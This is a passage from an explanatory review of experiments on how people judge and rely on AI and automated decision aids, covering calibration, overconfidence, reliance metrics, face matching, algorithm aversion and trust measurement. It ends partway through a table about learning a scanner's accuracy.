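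Average accuracy was 90.1 percent without the aid and 90.6 percent with it. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation higher in ability gained 0.685 points less from the aid. Among equally able radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.493 points more. This difference is small, but it is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points.

When Martin left calibration out of the analysis, the coefficient for ability shrank to −0.339 and was no longer statistically significant. More able radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the two associations partly cancel out in an analysis of ability alone. This may help explain why radiologists' unaided performance did not consistently predict how much they benefited in an earlier analysis of some of the same data.

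These coefficients describe differences between radiologists, not what would happen if a radiologist became better calibrated. They also vary between the three experimental designs that Martin combined. The calibration coefficient was 0.812 among the 35 radiologists in one design, but 0.481 and 0.153 in the other two, neither of which was statistically significant. A finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy separately at ten levels of confidence, gave 0.363, which was also not significant.

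Better calibration was associated with larger gains in every version of the analysis, so the pattern is probably not a fluke of one design, but its size is very uncertain. An analysis by researchers not involved in the original study would be more convincing.

### Overrating oneself and the aid together

Unlike the people judging faces, who knew roughly how good their aid was, users of language models usually have to guess. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-4o. Participants had to send it at least one message about each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved, how many they would have solved alone, and how many ChatGPT would have solved alone.

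| Problems solved out of 20 | Average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |

The actual figure for people alone comes from 3,543 people in an earlier study. Some participants must have entered impossible numbers for ChatGPT alone, because answers between 0 and 20 with this average could not vary as much as theirs did. But the groups whose answers varied less averaged close to 18, so a few extreme answers do not explain the overestimate.

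Participants overestimated both their own performance and ChatGPT's, but correctly expected ChatGPT to do better. They thought it would solve about six more problems than they would, and the true difference was about four. The overestimates matter less for choosing between one's own answer and ChatGPT's than for deciding whether to check an answer or whether the combined result is good enough to use.

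Participants' confidence in individual answers was a poor guide to which ones needed checking. They were 82 percent confident on average when they were right and 77 percent confident when they were wrong. When a correct and an incorrect answer were picked at random from the same participant, the participant was more confident in the correct one only about 62 percent of the time. Many people had little basis for a judgement of their own, since 59 percent described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others.

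A second study by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that the language model did not make people worse judges of themselves. They compared 245 people who had ChatGPT with 207 who did not, and promised both groups a bonus for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1, while those without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups therefore overestimated themselves by nearly four problems.

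A score achieved with help can still give a false impression of what someone can do without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an earlier study in which students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model then did worse in an exam without it and did not recognise the decline.

People sometimes rate the aid below themselves even when their own answers are no more accurate. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied 58 players of an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood vessels in mouse brains are flowing or stalled. The players judged 40 videos with a simulated aid that was right 75 percent of the time, and saw the correct answer after each one. With the aid's help, their own answers were also 75 percent correct. They rated their own performance at 3.19 on a five-point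 scale and the aid's at 2.45.

The players then judged another 40 videos without seeing the correct answers. The aid was exactly as accurate as before, but its average rating rose to 3.32. One plausible reason is that the players no longer saw its mistakes. If so, whether people overrate or underrate an aid depends partly on whether they can see its errors. Errors in ChatGPT's reasoning about a logic problem, for example, are easy to miss.

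### Self-assured users

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, tested the prediction that people who overrate themselves will be reluctant to take advice. They had 529 people play a game called the Diner's Dilemma, in which three diners repeatedly eat together and split the bill. Each orders a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. In any single round a diner does better by ordering lobster, but the group does better if everybody orders hot dogs. The other two diners were computer players that mostly copied the participant's previous order. An aid called the Dining Guru recommended a dish.

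Participants made the better choice 59 percent of the time. The aid's advice was right 78 percent of the time in its best version and 60 percent in its worst, so following it would not, on average, have made participants less accurate. Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with games of this kind. After some training, they took an 11-question test of their understanding of this one.

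People who claimed more familiarity did worse on the test, with a correlation of about −0.30. They also took the aid's advice less often, by 0.29 standard deviations for each standard deviation of claimed familiarity, yet they reported trusting it more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these participants may have thought the advice was good but believed they could do better, or may have wanted to please the researchers.

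Participants rated both familiarity and trust by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so another possible explanation is that some of them tended to agree with any statement. If those people also paid less attention, they would do badly on the test and ignore the aid without being overconfident. Familiarity is also an imperfect measure of confidence, since people can be familiar with a game and still know that they play it badly.

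*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) measured self-assessment more directly. The study gave 249 people six logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice that was right on four of the six, and could then change their answer. Afterwards they estimated how many of their final answers were correct, and 101 people guessed too high.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, these overestimators adopted it 32 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for people who had estimated their score correctly. The gap was wider when the advice was right and the person was wrong, at 27 versus 58 percent. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own competence leads to under-reliance.

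Their method cannot establish that, because rejecting good advice can itself cause someone to be classed as an overestimator. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right and differ only in how they use the advice. One accepts the aid's correct answer to a hard question, scores four and is classed as accurate. The other rejects it, scores three and is classed as an overestimator.

### Unskilled and unaware, or unlucky?

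Both studies draw on a 1999 finding by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that people who scored worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic greatly overestimated their results. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes. If so, the people who most need an aid will be the least likely to realise it.

Critics reply that the pattern may be a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. A test score reflects luck as well as ability. Many of the people with the lowest scores were unlucky, so their estimates will look too high even if they know their own ability perfectly.

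The effect can be strong in a short test. Suppose that everyone has an even chance of answering each of six questions correctly, and that everyone sensibly estimates a score of three. About 34 percent will score below three and appear to overestimate themselves, and another 34 percent will score above three and appear to underestimate themselves. The two groups will differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

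He and colleagues sorted people in this way based on six questions. Some participants then had a tutorial and answered six more. Accuracy rose from 46 to 51 percent among those who had overestimated themselves and fell from 73 to 55 percent among the underestimators. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators overconfident or less willing to use the aid. But if much of the original difference was luck, the two groups would have moved closer together without any tutorial.

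Fernandes and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from luck with a statistical model. It treats each person's skill, θ, as something that the test measures imperfectly:

expected share correct = Φ(θ)

expected estimate of that share = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The bias, b, is positive when people in general overrate themselves. The noise, σ, measures how poorly estimates follow skill. When σ is above 1, estimates bunch towards the middle, so the least skilled people overrate themselves more than the most skilled do.

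Among people without ChatGPT, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78, so someone able to solve 31 percent of the problems expects to have solved 44 percent, while someone able to solve 69 percent expects 66 percent. Among people with ChatGPT in the first study, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, so people at those two skill levels would expect 48 and 83 percent. Both would overrate themselves by a similar amount, and the classic pattern almost disappears.

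This is better evidence than a comparison of raw scores, but it does not show that unskilled people have less insight than others, because the model uses one value of σ for everyone in a group. A high value means that people in general know little about where they stand, so they reasonably guess somewhere near the middle.

Regression to the mean cannot explain why people overestimate themselves on average, because good and bad luck cancel out across a whole group. It also cannot explain the negative correlation that Schaffer and colleagues found, because they measured familiarity before the game and knowledge with a separate test, so random error would only have pulled the correlation towards zero. Caplin and colleagues avoided most of the problem by measuring people's traits on one set of faces and their results on another, and Martin left each patient out when calculating the traits used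 to explain that patient's result.

### Assuming that the aid finds the same things hard

A person can rate an aid accurately overall and still misjudge it on particular cases. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked how people predict which problems an AI model will solve. They used 414 school mathematics problems and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. People solved 67 percent of the problems on average, and ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

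One group of 222 participants predicted whether a randomly chosen person would solve a given problem, and another group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT would. For each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate predictions would have fallen by the full ten points for a person and stayed about the same for ChatGPT. Participants realised that ChatGPT was different from a person, but they underestimated the difference.

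The same assumption affected what participants learned from a result. Their expectations of ChatGPT fell further when they found out it had failed a problem that people find easy than when it had failed a hard one. Their expectations rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. This is a sensible way to judge a student, because a student who cannot do simple sums will probably not manage algebra.

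Dreyfuss and Raux then gave 117 people a choice between a human and an AI model on two sets of problems. Humans were right 78 percent of the time on the easy set and 23 percent on the hard set, while the model was right 66 percent of the time on both. Choosing humans for the easy problems and the model for the hard ones gives an average accuracy of 72 percent, compared with 66 percent for using the model on everything.

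Participants made 60 choices and saw whether each one succeeded before settling on a final policy. When the model had a name and a humanlike manner, 34 percent chose it for both sets and 55 percent found the best division. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15 percent chose it for both and 73 percent found the best division. People seem less likely to expect human strengths and weaknesses from a system that is not presented as humanlike.

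The researchers also tested the idea on a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents examples of its failures. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice about where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice about baby food.

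The unreasonable mistakes lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's performance 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the people who saw unreasonable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of those who saw reasonable ones. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this reaction an error because most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. But the parents could not have known that, and a bizarre answer from another system might be a good reason to distrust it.

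ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may fail on different problems, but people may still misjudge them in the same way. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

### When people do recognise expertise

*You Complete Me*, a paper from the Toyota Research Institute, reports a more encouraging result. In its online experiments, people identified objects with the help of an AI assistant. In some versions the assistant was good at the same things as the participant, and in others it was good at exactly what the participant was not. Participants could tell which parts of the task the assistant was an expert in and adjusted their reliance accordingly, and the combined performance improved.

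In the blood vessel game, Inkpen and colleagues gave some players an aid that missed 9 out of 20 stalled vessels but misjudged only 1 out of 20 flowing ones, and gave others an aid with the opposite weakness. Afterwards, only 9 of the 33 players who answered a question about these aids knew which kind of vessel caused more errors. Most thought the errors were evenly spread, even though they had seen the correct answers to 40 videos.

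The difference may lie in what people can see before they decide. Someone looking at an unfamiliar bird knows that it is a bird, and can remember that the assistant is good at birds. Knowing that the aid is bad at stalled vessels doesn't help a player in the same way, because the player has yet to work out whether the vessel is stalled. The player would have to keep track of the aid's answers instead, and notice that "stalled" was right 11 times out of 12 and "flowing" only 19 times out of 28. The two sets of mathematics problems were easier to tell apart because Dreyfuss and Raux labelled them by colour, and most people eventually found the best division.

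An aid should also be easier to judge when it makes the kinds of mistakes that people make. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews evidence that people use their own eyesight to judge what an AI system can detect. They can often predict when the system will misclassify an image, presumably because a blurred or cluttered picture is hard for both. This method fails when the system misclassifies a picture that looks clear to a person.

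Wording can also help, but only if it reflects the assistant's actual knowledge. In the Toyota experiments, participants relied more on the assistant when its explanations endorsed an answer and less when they distanced the assistant from it.

People who recognise where an aid is strong must still work out where they themselves are weak, and participants in Fügener and colleagues' delegation experiment did this badly.

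## Experiments on behaviour: what people do with the advice

People do not always act on their beliefs about an aid, so experimenters also record how people respond when its advice is right and when it is wrong. In some of these experiments, people reject far too much good advice, while in others they accept almost anything. The results conflict partly because the experimenters set up the task differently.

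### Two ways to present advice

In one standard design, participants answer a question, see the aid's answer and can then change their own. In the other, the advice comes with the question and participants answer only once. Researchers using the second design need a control group or a separate unaided test to find out how people would have done without help.

Some researchers have used both designs on the same task. In one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, members of the public predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Some saw a statistical model's prediction at the start, and others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the model's.

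When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) applies this idea to pensions. Participants split a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, see an AI system's recommendation and can then revise their split. The researchers record whether people move towards the recommendation and how much of the suggested change they make. Someone who raises a fund's share from 20 to 30 percent after seeing a recommendation of 50 percent has made a third of the suggested change, so the advice has a weight of one third.

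### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains a scheme by Max Schemmer and colleagues that many researchers use for questions with right and wrong answers. The scheme covers cases in which either the participant's first answer or the advice is right, but not both.

| First answer | Advice | Participant keeps first answer | Participant adopts advice |
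|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the aid |

Each row gives one measure:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all cases in the first row

relative reliance on the aid = correct reliance on the aid / all cases in the second row

Both measures are 1 for someone who always chooses correctly. A person who adopts all opposing advice scores 1 for reliance on the aid and 0 for self-reliance, and a person who never changes an answer scores the reverse, so neither score is very informative without the other. In the accuracy formula used for the airport screener, relative reliance on the aid is the hit rate, and relative self-reliance is one minus the false alarm rate. The screener's scores of 0.40 and 0.80 could be good or poor depending on how often the software is right when it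 disagrees with the screener, which neither measure reflects.

### What each design hides

When participants answer first and the aid then agrees with them, researchers can't tell whether they were ready to follow the aid or ignored it, because the final answer would be the same. Asking for a first answer also makes people think about the question and commit themselves, which someone who pastes a question into a chatbot may never do. These experiments could therefore make people look more independent than they are in everyday use.

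The aid may also influence people's first answers. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of a diagnostic tool. During the study, the researchers realised that repeated advice could influence the answers people gave before seeing the next piece of advice. Someone who gradually learns to answer as the tool does will disagree with it less often. The two reliance measures would not capture that influence, because they include only cases of disagreement.

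Showing the advice first is closer to how many people use aids, but researchers can't see what each person would have answered alone. A participant who gives the aid's answer may have followed it or may have already known the answer. Comparing participants with a control group gives only the average effect. If people are right on 70 percent of questions without an aid and on 50 percent when they see wrong advice, the advice lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points overall, but the comparison doesn't show which participants would have answered differently without it.

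### Mostly keeping one's own answer

In the largest pooled analysis, Berger and colleagues found that people relied too little on the advice. Their ten datasets contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people about 3,220 cases. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, other doctors looked for lesions in colonoscopies, and members of the public did tasks such as spotting deepfake videos and judging the truth of headlines.

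The aids were right 77 percent of the time. They contradicted people's own answers in about a third of cases, correctly in 21 percent of all cases and incorrectly in 13 percent. People adopted the correct opposing advice only 34 percent of the time and rejected the incorrect opposing advice 80 percent of the time.

People who rarely change their answers will reject most wrong advice whether or not they can tell it is wrong, so the second figure is weak evidence of good judgement. In 1,000 typical cases, these rates give 210 disagreements in which the aid is right and 130 in which it is wrong. People adopt the advice in 71 of the first group and keep their own answer in 104 of the second, so they are right in 175 of the 340 disagreements. They would have been right in 210 if they had always followed the aid.

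In five of the datasets, the same people worked with and without the aid, so Berger and colleagues could sort them by their unaided accuracy. Weaker performers needed the aid more, but the researchers found no systematic difference between them and stronger performers in how readily they accepted advice or how well they told good advice from bad.

### A second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues use the name "hybrid confirmation tree" for their tiebreaker arrangement, in which the person and the aid first judge each case separately. They tested it on answers that people had given without an aid, trying every possible pairing of a first person with a second.

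The tree was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the aid had correctly contradicted the first person, the second person sided with it 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as people adopt such advice. The second person was worse at stopping the aid's errors, rejecting only 47 percent of its incorrect opposing answers.

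In the same 1,000 cases, the second person would be right in about 149 of the disagreements when the aid is right and 61 when it is wrong. The total, 210, is 35 more than people with advice get right, which is close to the measured gain. Always following the aid would also give 210 correct answers. These are rounded averages from differing datasets, but they suggest that much of the tree's advantage comes from overcoming people's reluctance to accept good advice.

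A second person had to break the tie in 22 percent of cases for book reviews and 49 percent for fake hotel reviews. When the first person was a low performer, the tree beat advice by 17 points if the tiebreaker was a high performer, but did 1 point worse than advice if the tiebreaker was another low performer. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest keeping scarce experts for the tiebreaks, so that a senior doctor, for example, would see only the cases where a junior colleague and the aid disagree.

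The procedure also does badly when hardly anyone can do the task. Berger and colleagues made 16 comparisons between it and advice that came with explanations or extra information about the aid. The procedure was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in 3, all of them about fake hotel reviews, which people judged barely better than chance. It found more of the true cases, such as cancers, in every dataset, but correctly cleared more of the harmless ones in only half.

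Nobody in the analysis worked as a tiebreaker. A doctor who receives only disputed cases will know that each one is difficult, and may guess which answer came from the aid. The comparison also gives the tree up to 50% more human labour than one person working with advice. The results are good evidence that independent answers contain information that people fail to use when they receive advice, but don't show how the procedure would perform in a clinic.

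### Overruling a more accurate system

Face matching is a useful test because the automated aid can be far more accurate than the person. A border officer comparing a traveller with a passport photograph must decide whether the two faces belong to the same person. With unfamiliar faces, people typically get 10 to 30 percent of these decisions wrong, while many of the best recognition systems are more than 99.9 percent accurate on high-quality images. Organisations still often require a person to make the final decision because the systems make mistakes.

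Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, review five earlier experiments by two of the same researchers. Participants saw a simulated system's decision before giving their own. The system's decisions came from a real recognition algorithm, but the researchers added errors to see whether people caught them. People improved when the system was more than 90.5 percent accurate, but on average they never did as well as the system alone.

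Among 101 of these participants, most errors made with the system's help came from overruling a correct answer. They were right on 75.8 percent of pairs of faces without the system and 85.0 percent with it. The system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs in the assisted part, or 97.6 percent. The average participant therefore made about 13 errors in that part, at most two of which can have come from following the system.

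The 2024 experiment had 160 participants and a system that was 95 percent accurate. Again, most people improved with the system's help, but their average accuracy stayed below the system's, even among those who said they trusted it. A few participants, however, reached 100 percent, which means they accepted all its correct answers and caught all its errors. Their oversight improved on the system's accuracy, and Carragher and colleagues suggest that employers might select people for this ability.

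Carragher and colleagues report that, in another face-matching study, a team led by John Howard found that people shifted their decisions towards the system's whether or not it was right. A later study found a stronger shift when the faces were masked. People can shift towards the system's answer and still rely on it too little, if they don't shift far enough when it is correct.

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, found a similar shortfall in a task people find much harder. Participants moved their own ship around a screen and watched six others to find out which one was hunting or shadowing them. In earlier studies, people without help had been right about half the time. An aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship made participants faster and more accurate. They often followed it, but still made less use of it than they could have.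 According to Patton and colleagues, a person and an aid together usually score between the person alone and the aid alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people with an AI system did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. The combination tended to outperform both people alone and the system alone when people were more accurate than the system, but it tended to do worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate.

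Campagner and colleagues' clinical datasets split the same way. Berger and colleagues still consider it largely unknown which combinations of people and AI will outperform either alone. Their evidence suggests that the usual obstacle is how people handle disagreements.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, people had to choose an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, July), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also let people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could ask a language model for help.

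The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong. The questions asked about details that little text on the internet mentions, and the model made up an answer almost every time. This solves a common problem in studying reliance, which is that following a good aid is sensible, but it also means the experiments cannot show how people use aids in general. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got most of these questions right and failed consistently only on the hardest.

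In one experiment with 310 people, those without the model declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 3 percent. In the other four experiments, when no money was at stake, the rate was between 17 and 36 percent without the model and between 1 and 6 percent with it.

People with access to the model answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the experiments, again without money at stake, they answered 9.2 percent correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. So some participants must have given up answers they knew or would have guessed correctly. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100 in the experiment that measured it.

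Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with older research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. They suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They acknowledge that their data also fit other explanations. People may trust the model, or may find it easier to give its answer than their own.

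To see whether people would be more careful if errors cost them money, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. In the experiment that repeated these rules with every question, participants with access to the model asked for its help an average of 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 times without payment. Their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 percent, and they declined 8 percent of the questions instead of 2 percent.

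People with the model still declined far less often than people without it, who declined 41 percent of the time under the same payment rule. The averages imply that participants lost about 3 cents each over the six questions without the model and about 36 cents with it. The researchers had predicted that the model would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this. Payment made people somewhat more cautious whether or not they had the model.

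Advice affected participants even when they had not asked for it. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. The share of questions that participants declined fell from 35 to 1 percent without payment and from 39 to 7 percent with payment.

It is less clear whether these participants behaved unreasonably. Each wrong answer they copied is a case of over-reliance, but they had no warning that this model was much worse than the ones they probably knew. If someone can't remember a turtle's colour and chatbots have mostly given them correct answers before, they have some reason to accept the chatbot's answer. Copying would be harder to defend if people had seen the model fail or could easily have checked its answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, and have not tested whether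 people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

### Why the results conflict

Experimenters can reach opposite conclusions about reliance partly because their experiments differ in how often the aid is wrong. A person might follow any aid 70 percent of the time, whatever the question. In the face-matching task, where the system is right on 82 of 84 pairs, this person would reject about 25 correct answers and accept one or two wrong ones. On the six film questions, where the model is always wrong, the same person would accept about four wrong answers. One experimenter would report under-reliance and the other over-reliance, though the person behaved the same way in both experiments.

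Experiments that include both good and bad advice avoid this problem. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between investment providers and paid them more for better choices. Some participants decided alone, and others got advice from an AI chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human financial adviser. The researchers controlled whether the advice was correct or biased.

A correct chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by almost 30. By these figures, people were poor at telling good advice from bad, so it makes little sense to say simply that they relied too much or too little on the chatbots.

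It probably also matters whether people get advice before or after they have their own answer. Berger and colleagues measured how people respond to advice that contradicts an answer they already have, while Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could ask the model before they had thought of an answer. But order cannot be the whole explanation, because in the face-matching experiments the system's decision came first and people still overruled it far too often.

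People's prior knowledge may explain more. Anyone can form an impression from two photographs, and most people feel able to recognise a face. But participants in the film experiments rated their confidence without the model at 30 out of 100, so many had no answer they trusted enough to weigh against the model's. Their answers from memory were still more accurate than the model's, which suggests that willingness to follow advice depends more on how sure people feel than on who is right.

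Advice may also affect confidence differently when people already have their own answer. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on an experiment with 440 people in which advice that contradicted their judgement was linked to lower confidence. The drop was larger among those who rejected the advice. People with no firm answer to the film questions may have felt helped by the model's answer rather than challenged by it.

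The effort needed to check advice varies just as widely. A participant in a face-matching task can look at the photographs again in a second. Someone comparing investment providers has to work out each one's total fees. One provider was always cheaper, but the University of Bayreuth (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the better deal "was not immediately obvious". Checking a film detail would mean finding the scene. When checking is slow, people may accept advice without believing it is especially good. Participants made fewer requests under Marcoccia and colleagues' payment rule, which shows that this kind of acceptance is partly a choice.

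Finally, aids fail in different ways. Von Felten and colleagues gave their participants two versions of the diagnostic tool, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many cases of dengue fever. The second version tended to diagnose dengue too often, and participants were worse at matching their reliance to its accuracy. The researchers had expected this because they thought people would find it harder to tell right advice from wrong when much of it named the same disease. The study had 46 participants and used one set of symptoms, so the result needs repeating, but it illustrates why two equally accurate aids could produce different levels of reliance.

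Another difficulty is that researchers often add errors at random or choose questions that will produce them, so people cannot use the signs that accompany real errors, such as a blurred image or an unusual question. But real errors may be no easier to catch when people make the same ones themselves, as they did with many of the errors in Berger and colleagues' data.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

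People may be reluctant to follow an aid because they dislike machines. The marketing researcher Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues popularised the term "algorithm aversion", which RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes as preferring flawed human judgement to an algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm make even one mistake. In 2015 experiments by Dietvorst's team, people could tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the person.

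Four years later, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation". Their participants estimated a number, saw advice and could revise the estimate. They gave the advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people.

Differences between the experiments may help explain why Dietvorst's team found aversion to algorithms and Logg's team found appreciation. Dietvorst's team showed people the model's mistakes, while Logg's participants mostly had no feedback. The experiments also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. Logg's team found that appreciation weakened when the alternative was people's own judgement rather than another person's. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own judgement, and people also tend to give too little weight to human advisers.

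For this reason, the low adoption rates in Berger and colleagues' data do not show algorithm aversion. To test for it, researchers have to give people comparable advice from a human and from an algorithm. Several have done so with investment advice, and their results conflict.

*Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes a study in which 3,600 people in the United States saw stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or a combination of both. Participants favoured the human forecasts, although women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI ones. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 participants with money at stake received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. Merkle tested for aversion to AI advice but found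 appreciation of it. The chatbots in Greubel and colleagues' experiment also influenced people more than human advice did.

The studies differ too much to support the conclusion that aversion is fading as people get used to chatbots. A market forecast concerns something nobody can know, whereas a choice between two fee structures has a correct answer. A chatbot that discusses a problem is also a different kind of adviser from a number labelled "AI".

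A field experiment with customers of a large European savings bank came closer to ordinary investing. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) compares advice from an AI system alone with advice over which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow the advice in their final investment decisions when a banker was involved.

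According to HEC Paris, the business school of lead author Cathy Yang, the presence of a human increased customers' emotional trust, which made the advice more persuasive when they were uncertain. If so, customers seem to have followed the advice because they felt reassured, not because they thought it was better or had judged which adviser had more expertise. The extra trust does no harm when the advice is good, but it would make bad advice more persuasive too.

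### What people say and what they do

Researchers use many different questionnaires to measure trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies published since 1992 that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. At least 16 used a questionnaire by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, which asks people how far they agree that the system is, for example, dependable or deceptive. Other studies used one of about a dozen alternatives, or a single question.

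Many questionnaires measure trust in how well a system performs, in how it works and in the purpose of the people who built it, but few of the studies analysed these separately. A customer might think a bank's chatbot is competent but suspect it favours the bank's own funds, and an average score would hide both opinions.

Researchers most often compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one, and counted a higher rating for the more reliable one as calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people can rank two systems correctly and still trust both too much. Some studies correlated trust with reliability, which has a similar weakness, because a person's trust could change far too much with each change in reliability and still correlate highly with it.

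Eighteen of the 96 studies compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand images over to an aid. The researchers rewarded speed and accuracy, so they could calculate how many images a participant should hand over. This gives a clear standard for reliance, but a participant who hands over too many may simply want less work. None of the 96 took place in the field, and only a few recruited experts.

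In the earlier face-matching data, people with a higher opinion of the system had improved more with its help. The 50 participants who said they would prefer a computer's help next time had improved by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for the 51 who would prefer a person's. Those who thought the system was better than they were had gained 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for those who thought themselves better. Improvement also rose with how accurate people judged the system to be relative to themselves, but the correlation was only 0.23, so these estimates accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in improvement.

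Carragher and colleagues had previously asked these questions only at the end, when people who had done well with the system had reason to like it. In the 2024 experiment they measured trust before and after, and people who trusted the system more relative to their self-confidence again gained more. When an aid is right 95 percent of the time, following it more often almost always improves accuracy. The same high relative trust would have been a disadvantage with the model in the film experiments.

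A preference for human or AI advisers can also have no effect on behaviour. In two experiments with 138 and 578 participants, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked people which kind of adviser they preferred, then had them play an investment game for money over 32 or 26 rounds with either human or AI advice. This design shows whether the preference affects how people respond to advice. In investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants, Kappes and colleagues (2026) reported that people preferred human advice but were influenced just as much by AI advice.

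Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the opposite preference and a similar gap. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often.

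Donations did not differ between the groups. People gave about as much with advice as without it, so the experiment cannot show whether chatbots and humans are equally persuasive when advice does have an effect. A donation also has no correct amount, so participants could not make a more accurate decision by listening to the better adviser. Even so, a researcher who had only asked participants which adviser was more convincing would have expected the chatbots to change their decisions.

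## How judgements of an aid change with experience

Someone who works with an aid every day sees many of its correct answers and errors. If the aid does not change, enough of this experience should correct even a badly mistaken first impression. But most users have only a short record to judge from, many errors are never discovered, and the aid may change before its user has learned how good it is.

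### What a short record can reveal

Suppose a screener knows that a new baggage scanner is right either 75 or 90 percent of the time, and considers the two equally likely. A correct answer is 1.2 times as likely from the better scanner (0.90/0.75), and an error is 0.4 times as likely (0.10/0.25). By Bayes' rule, the screener can work out the odds that this is the better scanner:

odds = 1.2^(number of correct answers) × 0.4^(number of errors)

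After nine correct answers and one error, the odds are about 2.06, a probability of 67 percent. After eight correct answers and two errors, the probability is 41 percent, so a single outcome can change which scanner the screener should consider more likely. Even a screener who does this calculation perfectly will often pick the wrong scanner.

| Bags with known outcomes | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
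|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 18% |
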